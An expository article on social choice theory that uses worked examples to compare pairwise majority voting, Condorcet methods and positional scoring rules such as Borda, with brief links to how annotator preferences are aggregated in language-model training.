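# Voting rules for combining pairwise preferences: majority, positional scoring, maximin and Bucklin

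## Rankings, pairwise judgements and the example used throughout

A voting rule is a procedure for turning several people's preferences over the same options into one collective decision. Social choice theory, the study of such procedures, goes back to an eighteenth-century argument between the French mathematicians Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet about who should win when voters rank more than two candidates. The same problem arises outside elections, and the same arithmetic applies, when a hiring committee chooses between applicants or when a company pays annotators to compare chatbot answers and gets contradictory verdicts.

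With two options, the obvious solution is to choose the one that more people prefer. With three or more, sensible procedures can give different answers, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that none of them is free of defects. Under mild assumptions, every rule either makes one voter a dictator or lets opinions about a third option change the group's verdict on two others (Zwicker 2016, *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*).

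### What goes in and what comes out

A source is anyone or anything whose preferences are being combined, such as a person, an annotator, a software agent or a language model. The older literature uses the term "voter". The options are called alternatives. A ranking orders all the alternatives from best to worst without ties. It must be transitive, so a source that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. A profile lists every source's ranking. Most rules ignore who submitted which ranking, so recording how many sources hold each one is usually enough.

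People pool preferences to choose a winner, rank all the alternatives, or predict an answer that one particular source never gave. A social choice function returns a winner, or several if they tie, while a social welfare function returns a ranking. Many rules can do both because they give each alternative a score, so one can either take the top scorer or sort the whole list. Predicting a source's missing answer is different because the right answer depends on that source, and the group may well disagree with that source.

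The input is often not a full set of rankings. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, note that a source might supply only part of an order because there are too many alternatives to rank or because it cannot compare some of them. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, take the view that a voter who lists only a few favourites may well have a complete order in mind that the collector doesn't know. If that is right, it makes sense to estimate the missing part, but there is nothing to estimate where the source has no view.

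### Thirteen sources, four alternatives

Suppose thirteen sources rank the alternatives A, B, C and D like this:

| Number of sources | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | A | D | C | B |

The standard way to condense a profile is to take the alternatives two at a time and count. Write N(x, y) for the number of sources that prefer x to y. For B against D, the five sources in the top row prefer B, as do the four with A C B D and the one with A B C D, so N(B, D) = 10 and N(D, B) = 3. Doing this for every ordered pair gives the pairwise table, in which each entry counts the sources that prefer the row alternative to the column alternative:

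| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | – | 6 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | – | 7 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 6 | – |

The margin of x over y is N(x, y) − N(y, x). B's margin over D is 7, and every other contest in the table has a margin of 1. When all n sources give complete rankings, the two counts for a pair add up to n, so the margin equals 2N(x, y) − n. As *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) notes, the margins are therefore all odd if n is odd and all even if n is even, which gives a quick check on the arithmetic.

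When rankings have gaps or ties, the margin no longer determines the vote counts. A margin of 2 could come from two sources against none or from four against two, and it is not obvious that these should count the same. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, show that the choice of measure can change the winner of a real election. On the ballots from the Govan ward in Glasgow's 2007 council election, one common rule elects Dornan if it measures defeats by margin, and Flanagan if it measures them by the number of votes on the winning side.

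C beats each of the other alternatives head to head, 7–6 every time. An alternative that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner. A loses to each of the others, also by 7–6, which makes it the Condorcet loser. The majorities here form an order, C above B above D above A, but this does not always happen. If three sources hold the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no alternative in it is a Condorcet winner, even though each source's ranking is consistent. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) cites McGarvey's proof that every possible pattern of majority wins and losses comes from some profile, and Debord's proof that the same is true of every pattern of margins that respects the odd-or-even condition.

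Four well-known rules each pick a different winner from the thirteen rankings. Plurality, which counts first places, picks A. Borda's rule, which gives an alternative one point each time a source ranks another below it, picks B. Maximin, which scores each alternative by its worst head-to-head result, picks C. Bucklin, which counts first places, then adds second places, and so on until some alternative has been counted in a majority of the rankings, picks D.

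So every alternative wins under some rule, including the Condorcet loser and an alternative that nobody ranks first. Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, a set of notes from a Harvard lecture, gives a profile of 100 voters in which plurality, Borda, the rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff (which repeatedly drops the alternative with the fewest first places) choose four different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a smaller example, with 21 voters, that illustrates the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. C is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 11 to 10, but all 21 voters prefer B to D while only 14 prefer C to D, and this difference leads Borda's rule to elect B. People construct these examples to make the rules disagree, so they don't show how often the rules disagree in practice.

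The same thirteen rankings show why guessing a missing answer is a separate task. Suppose one of the five sources with the ranking B D C A had never compared C with D. The other twelve favor C by 7 to 5, so a simple majority would wrongly guess that this source prefers C. Only four of the twelve agree with it on all five remaining pairs, and all four prefer D, so going by them gives the right answer here.

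### What the pairwise table leaves out

A table of pairwise counts is shorter than a profile but omits some of its information. The smallest example of this loss has two sources and three alternatives.

| | First source | Second source | Each pair | Bucklin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | A B C | C B A | 1–1 | B |
| Second profile | B A C | C A B | 1–1 | A |

The two profiles have identical pairwise tables, with every contest tied. Bucklin still gives different winners, because in each profile it picks the alternative that both sources rank second. Plurality also distinguishes the profiles, with A and C tied for the most first places in one and B and C in the other. Someone who has only the table cannot reproduce either rule's results. If they treat the alternatives alike, they can only declare a three-way tie in both profiles.

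Zwicker pictures this as cutting each ranking into its separate pairs and sorting the pairs into bins, one for A and B, another for B and C, and so on. The bins preserve every comparison but not which comparisons came from the same source. The source that prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first profile, but prefers C to B in the second. Nobody can recover this difference from the bins.

In 1977 Peter Fishburn classified voting rules by how much of this information they use. C1 rules depend only on which alternative wins each head-to-head contest. A rule that also depends on the counts is C2 if it gives the same outcome for any two profiles with the same pairwise table. All other rules are C3. Borda is C2 because an alternative's Borda score is the sum of its row in the table. Maximin is also C2 because it scores each alternative by the smallest number in its row. The two-source example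 proves that plurality and Bucklin are not C2.

C2 rules are attractive in practice because they need only aggregated pairwise information, as *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) points out. Instead of collecting full rankings, one can ask each source about a few pairs and pool the results. Language-model developers collect much of their human feedback in this form. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that most of the training methods they survey take only pairwise preferences as input, and so are C2 rules in Fishburn's sense.

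The classes don't form a scale from less information to more. Plurality is C3, but it uses only first places, and Zwicker says we should resist the idea that Borda needs less information than that. A profile can also be summarised by the number of sources that put each alternative in each position. For A in the thirteen-source profile, these counts are 6, 0, 0, 7, because six sources rank it first and seven rank it last. Plurality, Borda and Bucklin can all be computed from position counts. Pairwise counts don't determine position counts, and position counts don't determine pairwise majorities either. In the cycle A B C, B C A, C A B, every alternative appears once in each position. The same is true of A C B, B A C, C B A, where all the majorities are reversed.

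Whether the information that C2 rules discard is worth keeping largely depends on how one treats two sources with the rankings A B C and C B A, which disagree on every comparison. One view is that they cancel out, so adding two such sources to any profile should leave the result unchanged. Ding and colleagues call this condition Neutral Reversal and acknowledge that it is open to dispute. Another view is that the two sources together favour B, which neither puts last, over the more polarising A and C. Bucklin's answer fits this second view, which seems reasonable for two people looking for a compromise.

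Their other condition, Preferential Equality, says that if two sources both rank x immediately above y, either one swapping the two should have the same effect on the outcome. Ding and colleagues prove that, for complete rankings, a rule depends on the margins alone exactly when it satisfies both conditions. Their example shows that instant runoff violates Preferential Equality. In it, 37% of voters rank a Democrat first, a moderate Republican second and a more extreme Republican third, while another 3% put the Democrat first but prefer the extreme Republican to the moderate. A further 32% rank the extreme Republican first, then the moderate, then the Democrat, and the remaining 28% rank the moderate first, then the extreme Republican, then the Democrat. The extreme Republican wins. If the 3% switch to preferring the moderate to the extreme Republican, the extreme Republican still wins, but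 if an equal number of the voters who rank the extreme Republican first make the same switch, the moderate wins.

Ding and colleagues describe circumstances in which this unequal treatment would be fair, even though it looks unfair. The designer of the rule may know that the gap between first and second place matters more to people than the gap between second and third. Or voters may be sure of their favourite and toss a coin over the rest, in which case the lower part of a ranking is partly noise and there is little reason to give it equal weight. Whether preferences should be treated equally therefore depends on where they came from.

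### Error and real difference

Sources can disagree because some of them are wrong or because they want different things. If the thirteen sources are engineers ranking four bridge designs by the load each will carry, there is a correct order, and at least some of the engineers have missed it. But if they are neighbours ranking four uses for an empty plot of land, they can disagree without anyone being mistaken, and there may be no correct order. Both groups could give the same rankings, and therefore produce the same pairwise table.

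A rule should be judged differently in each case. For the engineers, it is natural to ask how likely the rule is to recover the truth, which requires a model of how sources make mistakes. Consulting more engineers should help, as long as they do not all share the same misconception. Consulting more neighbours gives a better picture of the neighbourhood but does not remove the conflict between them. Six of the thirteen rank A first and seven rank it last, so a rule has to be judged by how it treats both groups.

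The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ballot may express a voter's personal preference or a judgement about the candidates' relative strengths. People often assume one or the other without saying so. Halpern and colleagues argue that this has happened in language-model training, where developers commonly use human comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores possible answers. The standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and attribute their disagreements to noise around a shared judgement. Halpern and colleagues say this works well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But people from different backgrounds and cultures often have different ideas of what a good answer is, and then fitting a single score settles a conflict of values, whether or not the developers intended it to.

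The rankings alone cannot show which kind of disagreement is present, and most real cases are probably a mixture. Asking a source the same question more than once helps somewhat, because a source that keeps changing its answer is probably making errors. However, a consistent source may be making the same error each time.

The thirteen-source table also means different things under the two readings. If there is a truth to find, C's three 7–6 wins are weak evidence, since one source changing its mind would reverse any of them, and B's 10–3 win over D is the only strong evidence in the table. If the sources want different things, the 7–6 wins show directly that, for each rival, seven of the thirteen prefer C, and the narrow margins don't make that uncertain.

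## Majority voting on each pair

Pairwise majority voting compares two alternatives at a time and ranks the one that more sources prefer above the other. In the notation of the pairwise table, x goes above y if N(x, y) is larger than N(y, x), and the two tie if the counts are equal. The rule uses only which count is larger, so a 7–6 win has the same effect as a 13–0 win.

### May's theorem

With only two alternatives, it is hard to justify any other rule. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions:

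- The rule gives one definite result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all sources alike, so the result stays the same if two sources exchange votes (anonymity).
- It treats both alternatives alike, so if every source reverses its vote, the result reverses too (neutrality).
- If x is winning or tied and a source changes its vote in x's favour, x wins (positive responsiveness).

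*Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides by Hansen (2009), goes through the short proof. Suppose ten sources split 5–5 and some rule picks x. If all ten switch sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But the split is still 5–5, and under anonymity only the numbers matter, so the rule must pick x again. To avoid this contradiction, the rule must declare a tie at 5–5. If one source then moves from y to x, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in x's favour, and any further switches to x keep it there. By neutrality the same holds for y, so the larger camp always wins. May also allowed sources to be indifferent, and the same argument works when some are.

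Each condition excludes rules that people use. Giving a committee's chair two votes violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change a constitution violates neutrality, because it favours the existing text. Requiring a jury to be unanimous violates positive responsiveness, because an evenly divided jury still has no verdict after one juror changes sides. These rules may still be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the presumption of innocence as a reason to favour one of two alternatives.

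May thought his result would carry over to larger sets, because one could build the group's choice from its preferences on each pair. Arrow objected that this works only if the group's pairwise preferences are transitive. If the group picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, its choices from pairs don't determine what it should choose from all three. Arrow also pointed out that with more than two alternatives, May's conditions no longer identify a single rule, because plurality and adding up ranks also satisfy them.

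### When the majorities do not form a ranking

In the thirteen-source example, the pairwise majorities form the ranking C, B, D, A, although none of the sources has that ranking. A change in one source can break it. If one of the five sources with the ranking B D C A swaps its bottom two alternatives, A beats C by 7 to 6 and the other pairwise results stay the same. C then beats B, B beats D, D beats A, and A beats C, so the rule no longer gives a ranking or even a winner.

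The smallest cycle has three sources, with the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B. Whichever alternative the group chooses, two of the three sources prefer the same other alternative. If the group votes in rounds, with the winner of each round facing the next alternative, the alternative that enters last always wins. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order of the rounds can therefore choose the result.

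Some theorists see a benefit in cycles, because a minority that loses one vote can hope to join a different majority later. That benefit is of little help to someone who needs a ranking now. Cycles are also a problem for anyone fitting a reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that no single score per answer can reproduce a cycle of two-to-one preferences.

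By McGarvey's theorem of 1953, any pattern of majority wins and losses between pairs can arise. The construction uses two sources for each pair. For x to beat y, one source ranks x first, y second, and then all the other alternatives in some order. The second source ranks those other alternatives first, in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both sources prefer x to y, and they disagree about every other pair, so together they add 2 to the margin of x over y and nothing to any other margin. Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern with m(m − 1) sources for m alternatives, or twelve sources for four alternatives. For the pattern in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the construction gives two copies of the three-source cycle.

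### How often cycles occur

McGarvey's theorem shows only that cycles are possible. Estimating how likely they are requires an assumption about how sources come to hold their rankings, as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) notes. The usual baseline, impartial culture, is that each source independently picks one of the possible rankings at random. Three sources and three alternatives then give 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles, of which 12 (5.6%) produce cycles.

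For very large numbers of sources, the normal distribution gives the answer. A source that prefers A to B also prefers A to C with probability 2/3, so A's margins over its two rivals have a correlation of 1/3. The chance that A beats both is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 0.304. Each of the three alternatives has the same chance, so there is a Condorcet winner about 91.2% of the time. The same calculation with more rivals gives these figures:

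| Number of alternatives | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 36.9% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

These numbers assume impartial culture, in which each source ranks the alternatives at random, independently of the others, and this keeps every contest close to a tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much less likely.

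Evidence from real elections was thin for a long time. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, a review from 2014, describes opinions ranging from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant". *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) is the largest study of national elections since then. It uses surveys of 424,413 respondents taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, with unrated parties or candidates last.

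They found no parliamentary election in which a cycle prevented a Condorcet winner, and one presidential election in which it did, in Peru in 2011. To check whether sampling error could be hiding cycles, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the samples contained such a cycle. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups, and Alejandro Toledo was then the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of samples. Replacing missing ratings with each party's median rating made little difference to how often cycles appeared.

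Their survey of earlier work found only two national elections with a likely cycle, the American election of 2016 and the Danish one of 1994. They also mention Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, in which usually no party strictly beat all the others. Every election in that study had at least one party that no other party beat, so the lack of a strict winner was due to ties rather than cycles.

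In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* reports that samples drawn from German, French and American election surveys rarely contain cycles.

Condorcet winners are less common outside politics. Of the 22,309 internet polls that Todd and Volić examined, 73.62% had one, although some of the rest may have had ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider mix of data, including Formula 1 races, the Tour de France and rankings of cities. Of these "elections", 86% had an alternative that beat every other, and another 8% had one that never lost. For the city rankings, the figures were 37% and 28%, which leaves about a third where every city lost to some other city.

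So the low rates from national elections are probably a poor guide to what happens when a small panel ranks many similar alternatives. National electorates are large, and voters usually compare a few parties they already know how to place relative to each other. A panel of five annotators ranking ten chatbot answers is much smaller, and the annotators don't already know how the answers compare.

### Single-peaked preferences

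In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a condition under which cycles cannot occur, which is that preferences are single-peaked. This means the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that each source has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. Tax rates are the standard example. Someone who wants a rate of 30% will prefer 20% to 10%, and 40% to 50%, but may rank 20% and 40% either way.

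If the number of sources is odd and they are lined up by their favourite alternatives, the middle source's favourite, M, is the Condorcet winner. Against any alternative to M's left, M is preferred by the middle source and every source to its right, which together form a majority. The same argument works for alternatives to M's right, with the sides reversed. Black also proved that the majorities on the remaining pairs contain no cycles, so pairwise majority voting gives a complete ranking.

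The three-source cycle is not single-peaked, however the three alternatives are arranged on a line. If it were, no source would rank the middle alternative last, but in the cycle each alternative comes last for one source.

The condition is stronger than necessary. In 1966 Amartya Sen proved that majorities are transitive if, in every set of three alternatives, there is one that no source ranks best of the three, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks worst. The thirteen-source profile nearly meets this condition. All thirteen sources rank A either first or last, so every set of three that includes A meets it. The set of B, C and D fails only because one source, with the ranking A D C B, puts D first of the three. The majorities still form a ranking, so Sen's condition is also sufficient but not necessary.

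Barbaro and Kurella suggest that something like this explains their results. Voters' preferences over parties can avoid cycles without being perfectly single-peaked, as long as one or a few political divisions shape them. There is also some experimental evidence that deliberation helps by getting participants to think about the alternatives along the same dimension. If people care about several unrelated dimensions at once, however, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only with a symmetry among voters that Barbaro and Kurella consider highly unlikely in a national election.

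### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to find another rule that keeps the good features of majority voting and always produces a ranking. Arrow proved that there is none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, with three or more alternatives no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of rankings.
- Its result is always an ordering of the alternatives, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
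- If every source prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each source ranks x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No source is a dictator, whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference.

Pairwise majority voting meets all of the conditions except the second, because it sometimes produces a cycle. It accepts any rankings, respects unanimity, compares each pair separately, and gives no voter special power.

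The economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow's demand for an ordering, arguing that individuals should have consistent preferences but a group is not an individual. Arrow replied that transitivity keeps the group's choice from depending on the path taken to reach it, as it does when the three-source group votes in rounds. Relaxing the demand slightly doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy. This is a set of sources that decides the group's preference whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict group preference that contradicts its own.

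Someone who wants a ranking must therefore give up something else. Relying on single-peaked preferences means giving up the first condition, because the rule then works only for some combinations of rankings. More commonly, people give up independence and let preferences about other alternatives help settle a cycle.

### Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs

Three well-known rules turn any set of pairwise majorities into a ranking. If there is a Condorcet winner, they all put it first, and if the majorities already form a ranking, they all return that ranking. All three therefore give C, B, D, A for the thirteen sources. The rules can give different results when there is no Condorcet winner, but the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago argues that virtually all elections have one, so they would rarely need a rule for breaking cycles.

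Take nine sources with these rankings:

| Number of sources | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

Copeland's rule gives each alternative one point for every rival it beats and half a point for every tie. Here each alternative wins once, so all three tie. The rule does not account for the size of each win, so it cannot separate three alternatives in a cycle unless there are others to compare them with.

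Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that is closest to those of the sources. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, known as the Kendall tau distance, and Kemeny's rule minimises the sum of the distances to all the sources. For the ranking A B C, three sources disagree about A and B, two about B and C, and five about A and C, for a total of 10. The other five rankings all do worse:

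| Ranking | Total distance |
|---|---|
| A B C | 10 |
| B C A | 12 |
| B A C | 13 |
| C A B | 14 |
| A C B | 15 |
| C B A | 17 |

Ranking a pair against its majority adds that majority's margin to the total distance, so Kemeny's rule breaks a cycle by overruling the set of majorities whose margins have the smallest sum. Here it overrules C's win over A, which has a margin of only 1, and the result is A B C. Kemeny's ranking is also the most likely to be the true one under a simple model of how sources make errors.

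The ranked pairs rule starts with the biggest win and works down, accepting each result unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts B over C (7–2) and then A over B (6–3). These imply that A is above C, so it rejects C over A (5–4). The ranking is again A B C.

In this ranking A is above C, even though five of the nine sources prefer C to A. If all nine moved B to the bottom and kept their order of A and C, the majorities would be transitive and C would come first. The order of A and C therefore depends on where the sources rank B, which violates independence. Copeland's rule also violates it, since the same change turns a tie between A and C into a win for C.

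Kemeny and ranked pairs always agree on a three-way cycle with unequal margins, but they can disagree when there are four alternatives. Suppose the margins are as follows:

| Contest | Margin |
|---|---|
| B over C | 11 |
| B over D | 9 |
| A over B | 7 |
| C over A | 5 |
| D over A | 3 |
| C over D | 1 |

Ranked pairs accepts the three largest wins, which put A above B and B above both C and D. It then has to reject the wins of C and D over A, so it returns A B C D and overrules majorities with margins of 5 and 3, for a total of 8. Kemeny's rule returns B C D A, which moves A from first place to last, because this order overrules only A's win over B, with a margin of 7. Ranked pairs never overrules a larger majority to keep several smaller ones, but Kemeny's rule does if the smaller margins add up to more. Copeland's rule ties B and C at the top with two wins each, and A and D below them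 with one each.

Kemeny's rule is also much harder to compute. Copeland's rule only requires counting wins, and ranked pairs only requires sorting the contests and checking for cycles. The simplest way to find a Kemeny ranking is to try every possible ranking, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten alternatives and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Faster methods exist, but John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, the work any method needs in the worst case grows faster than any fixed power of the number of alternatives.

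### How many and how strongly

Pairwise majority voting ignores the margin of victory in each contest. If several annotators compare two chatbot answers and a developer keeps only the majority's choice as a training label, a 7–6 split and a 13–0 split produce the same label. This is easy to fix because the vote counts are available. Kemeny and ranked pairs already use them to break cycles.

Majority voting also ignores how strongly each source feels, which is the harder problem. Suppose seven neighbours would slightly prefer a car park to a playground, while six would be miserable without the playground. Majority voting chooses the car park. If each of the seven gains 1 unit of well-being and each of the six loses 3, the group is worse off by 11 units.

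A theorem by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor supports majority voting. If everyone has the same amount at stake and is equally likely to prefer either alternative, majority voting gives each person the best chance of getting what they want. But when stakes differ, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that weighting each vote in proportion to what that voter has at stake maximises total well-being.

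The standard reply is that rankings carry no information about intensity. The seven neighbours would submit the same ranking whether they cared slightly or desperately, so no rule that uses only rankings can distinguish the two cases. Arrow also argued that collecting more information wouldn't help. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, since nothing determines how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

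The reply is right about what a rule can do with rankings, but it doesn't show that intensity is unimportant. Sen and others have worked out what rules can do if comparisons between people are allowed. A survey can ask for ratings instead of rankings, but someone then has to decide whether one person's 9 out of 10 means the same as another's. Barbaro and Kurella's respondents had given ratings, and converting them to rankings avoided that question but treated a gap of one point like a gap of ten.

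## Positional scoring rules

A positional scoring rule gives each alternative points for its place in each source's ranking, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Sorting by total gives a ranking that can contain ties but never a cycle, because the totals are numbers. Most scoring rules also take into account how far apart a source places two alternatives, unlike a majority vote on each pair.

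### Score vectors

For m alternatives, a score vector lists the points s₁, s₂, …, sₘ for each place, from first to last. Xia and Conitzer require only that no place gets more points than the place above it. In k-approval, each source gives one point to each of its top k alternatives. Plurality is the case k = 1. Veto is the case k = m − 1, where each source gives a point to every alternative except its last, so the alternative with the fewest last places wins. Borda's rule gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0.

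The thirteen sources produce these scores:

| | Plurality (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2-approval (1, 1, 0, 0) | Veto (1, 1, 1, 0) | Borda (3, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6** | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 12 | **23** |
| C | 2 | 6 | **13** | 21 |
| D | 0 | **8** | 8 | 16 |

A has the most first places, D is most often in the top two, C is the only alternative that no source ranks last, and B has the highest Borda score. The rankings are the same in every column, so the winners differ only because the weights do.

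The Borda column is the sum of the other three, because (3, 2, 1, 0) is the sum of their score vectors. Any score vector is a weighted sum of k-approval vectors plus a constant, where the weight on k-approval is the gap between the points for place k and place k + 1. An alternative that leads in every k-approval column therefore wins whatever the weights are. In this profile each column has a different leader, so someone who prefers a particular winner can find weights that elect it.

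Small changes to the weights can also change the winner. Nauru elects its parliament with the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which favour first places more than Borda's do. With these weights, A and B tie at 7.75 points. A slightly larger weight for first place would elect A, the Condorcet loser, and a slightly smaller one would elect B.

When every source ranks every alternative, adding the same number to every weight, or multiplying every weight by the same positive number, does not change the result. For example, Borda originally gave one point for last place instead of zero, which produces the same winners. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between weights matter, so with three alternatives any score vector can be written as (1, s, 0), where s is 0 for plurality, 1/2 for Borda and 1 for veto.

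### Why Borda needs only the pairwise table

Since x gets one Borda point for each alternative that a source ranks below it, one can also count its points by going through its rivals one at a time. For the rival y, x gets a point from every source that prefers x to y, which makes N(x, y) points. Adding up over all the rivals gives

Borda score of x = sum of N(x, y) over every other alternative y

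which is the sum of x's row in the pairwise table. B's row is 7 + 6 + 10 = 23, and C's is 7 + 7 + 7 = 21.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) notes that summing each alternative's margins gives the same ranking as Borda scores. The sum for x is twice its Borda score minus n(m − 1). For the thirteen sources, the sums are 7 for B, 3 for C, −3 for A and −7 for D. An alternative with a sum of zero would have the average Borda score, which is 19.5 here.

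Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen source prefers the alternative to a randomly chosen rival. B received 23 of a possible 39 points, so its score is 59%, while C's is 54%. Borda's rule thus measures how well an alternative does against an average rival, so the score depends on which rivals are included.

The only scoring rules that can be computed from the pairwise table are Borda, its rescaled versions and the useless rule that gives every place the same points. The two-source example from earlier shows why, because its two profiles (A B C with C B A, and B A C with C A B) have the same table. In the first profile, A gets s₁ + s₃ points and B gets 2s₂. In the second, they swap scores. If the two scores differ, the rule ranks A and B in opposite orders in the two profiles, which is impossible for a rule computed from the table alone. So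 s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂, which means that the gap between first and second place is the same as the gap between second and third.

The argument extends to longer rankings. If every ranking has the same extra alternatives above and below A, B and C, the two tables remain identical, and the three can occupy any three consecutive places. The gaps between consecutive scores must therefore all be equal, which makes the score vector Borda's. To get the same result for winners, one can add to both profiles sources that put A and B in the top two places, half in each order, until no other alternative can win.

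### Young's axioms

One argument for adding up points is that it satisfies an axiom called consistency. If two separate groups of sources consider the same alternatives and share at least one winner, consistency requires the merged group to elect exactly the shared winners. Scoring rules satisfy it because the merged group's scores are the sums of the two groups' scores, so an alternative with the top score in both groups also has the top score in the merged group.

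The economist Peyton Young proved in 1975 that a consistent rule that treats all sources alike and all alternatives alike must be a scoring rule, as Maskin (2025) explains in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The proof also requires continuity, meaning that a large enough group can always outvote a small one. Without it, a rule could use a second score vector to break ties left by the first.

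Consistency is a demanding condition, and it conflicts with electing Condorcet winners. Consider these two groups:

| Group | Rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six sources | two each of A C B, C B A and B A C | a symmetric cycle |
| Three sources | two of A B C, one of B A C | A beats B 2–1 and C 3–0 |

In the group of six, the three alternatives are in the same position, so a rule that treats all sources alike and all alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie. In the group of three, a rule that elects Condorcet winners picks A. Consistency then requires A to win when the groups merge. But among all nine sources, B beats both A and C by 5 to 4, so B is the Condorcet winner. No rule with this equal treatment can therefore both be consistent and always elect the Condorcet winner. Scoring rules elect A here, except for veto, which ties A and B.

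Whether this counts against Condorcet or against consistency depends on how one interprets the six sources. Donald Saari, a mathematician and one of Borda's main modern defenders, thinks that a perfectly balanced cycle is a tie and should cancel out. The other three sources would then decide, and they favour A. A defender of Condorcet would answer that four of the six sources prefer B to A, and that this is still evidence about B and A even though C is also in the cycle.

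Young had characterised Borda's rule itself in 1974. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, list his four axioms:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- Consistency, which they call reinforcement.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one source, its favourite wins.
- Cancellation: if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the alternatives tie.

Terzopoulou and Endriss regard cancellation as the most important of these for singling out Borda. Plurality fails it in the two-source profile A B C and C B A, where plurality elects A and C but not B. Anyone who thinks B is the better compromise in that profile must also reject cancellation and therefore this argument for Borda. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) credits Shmuel Nitzan and Ariel Rubinstein with the corresponding 1981 result for complete rankings.

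Pavel Chebotarev and Elena Shamis listed more than forty characterisations of scoring rules in 1998, according to *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules*.

### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Borda's rule violates Arrow's independence condition, but Maskin argues that the condition is too strict. Its main purpose is to prevent spoilers, and he thinks a weaker condition can do that.

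His example of a spoiler uses three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank them Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality with 40% of first places, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win, even though no voter had changed their preference between Kasich and Trump.

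A second example shows what Maskin thinks Arrow's condition gets wrong. Of 100 sources, 45 have the ranking x z y and 55 have y x z. The Borda scores are 145 for x, 110 for y and 45 for z, so x wins. If the 45 change their ranking to x y z, the scores become 145 for x, 155 for y and 0 for z, so y wins. Arrow's condition forbids this change of winner, because every source still ranks x and y in the same order. But no source ranks z first, so z is not splitting a vote. Maskin suggests that we can infer something from z's position about how strongly the 45 prefer x to y.

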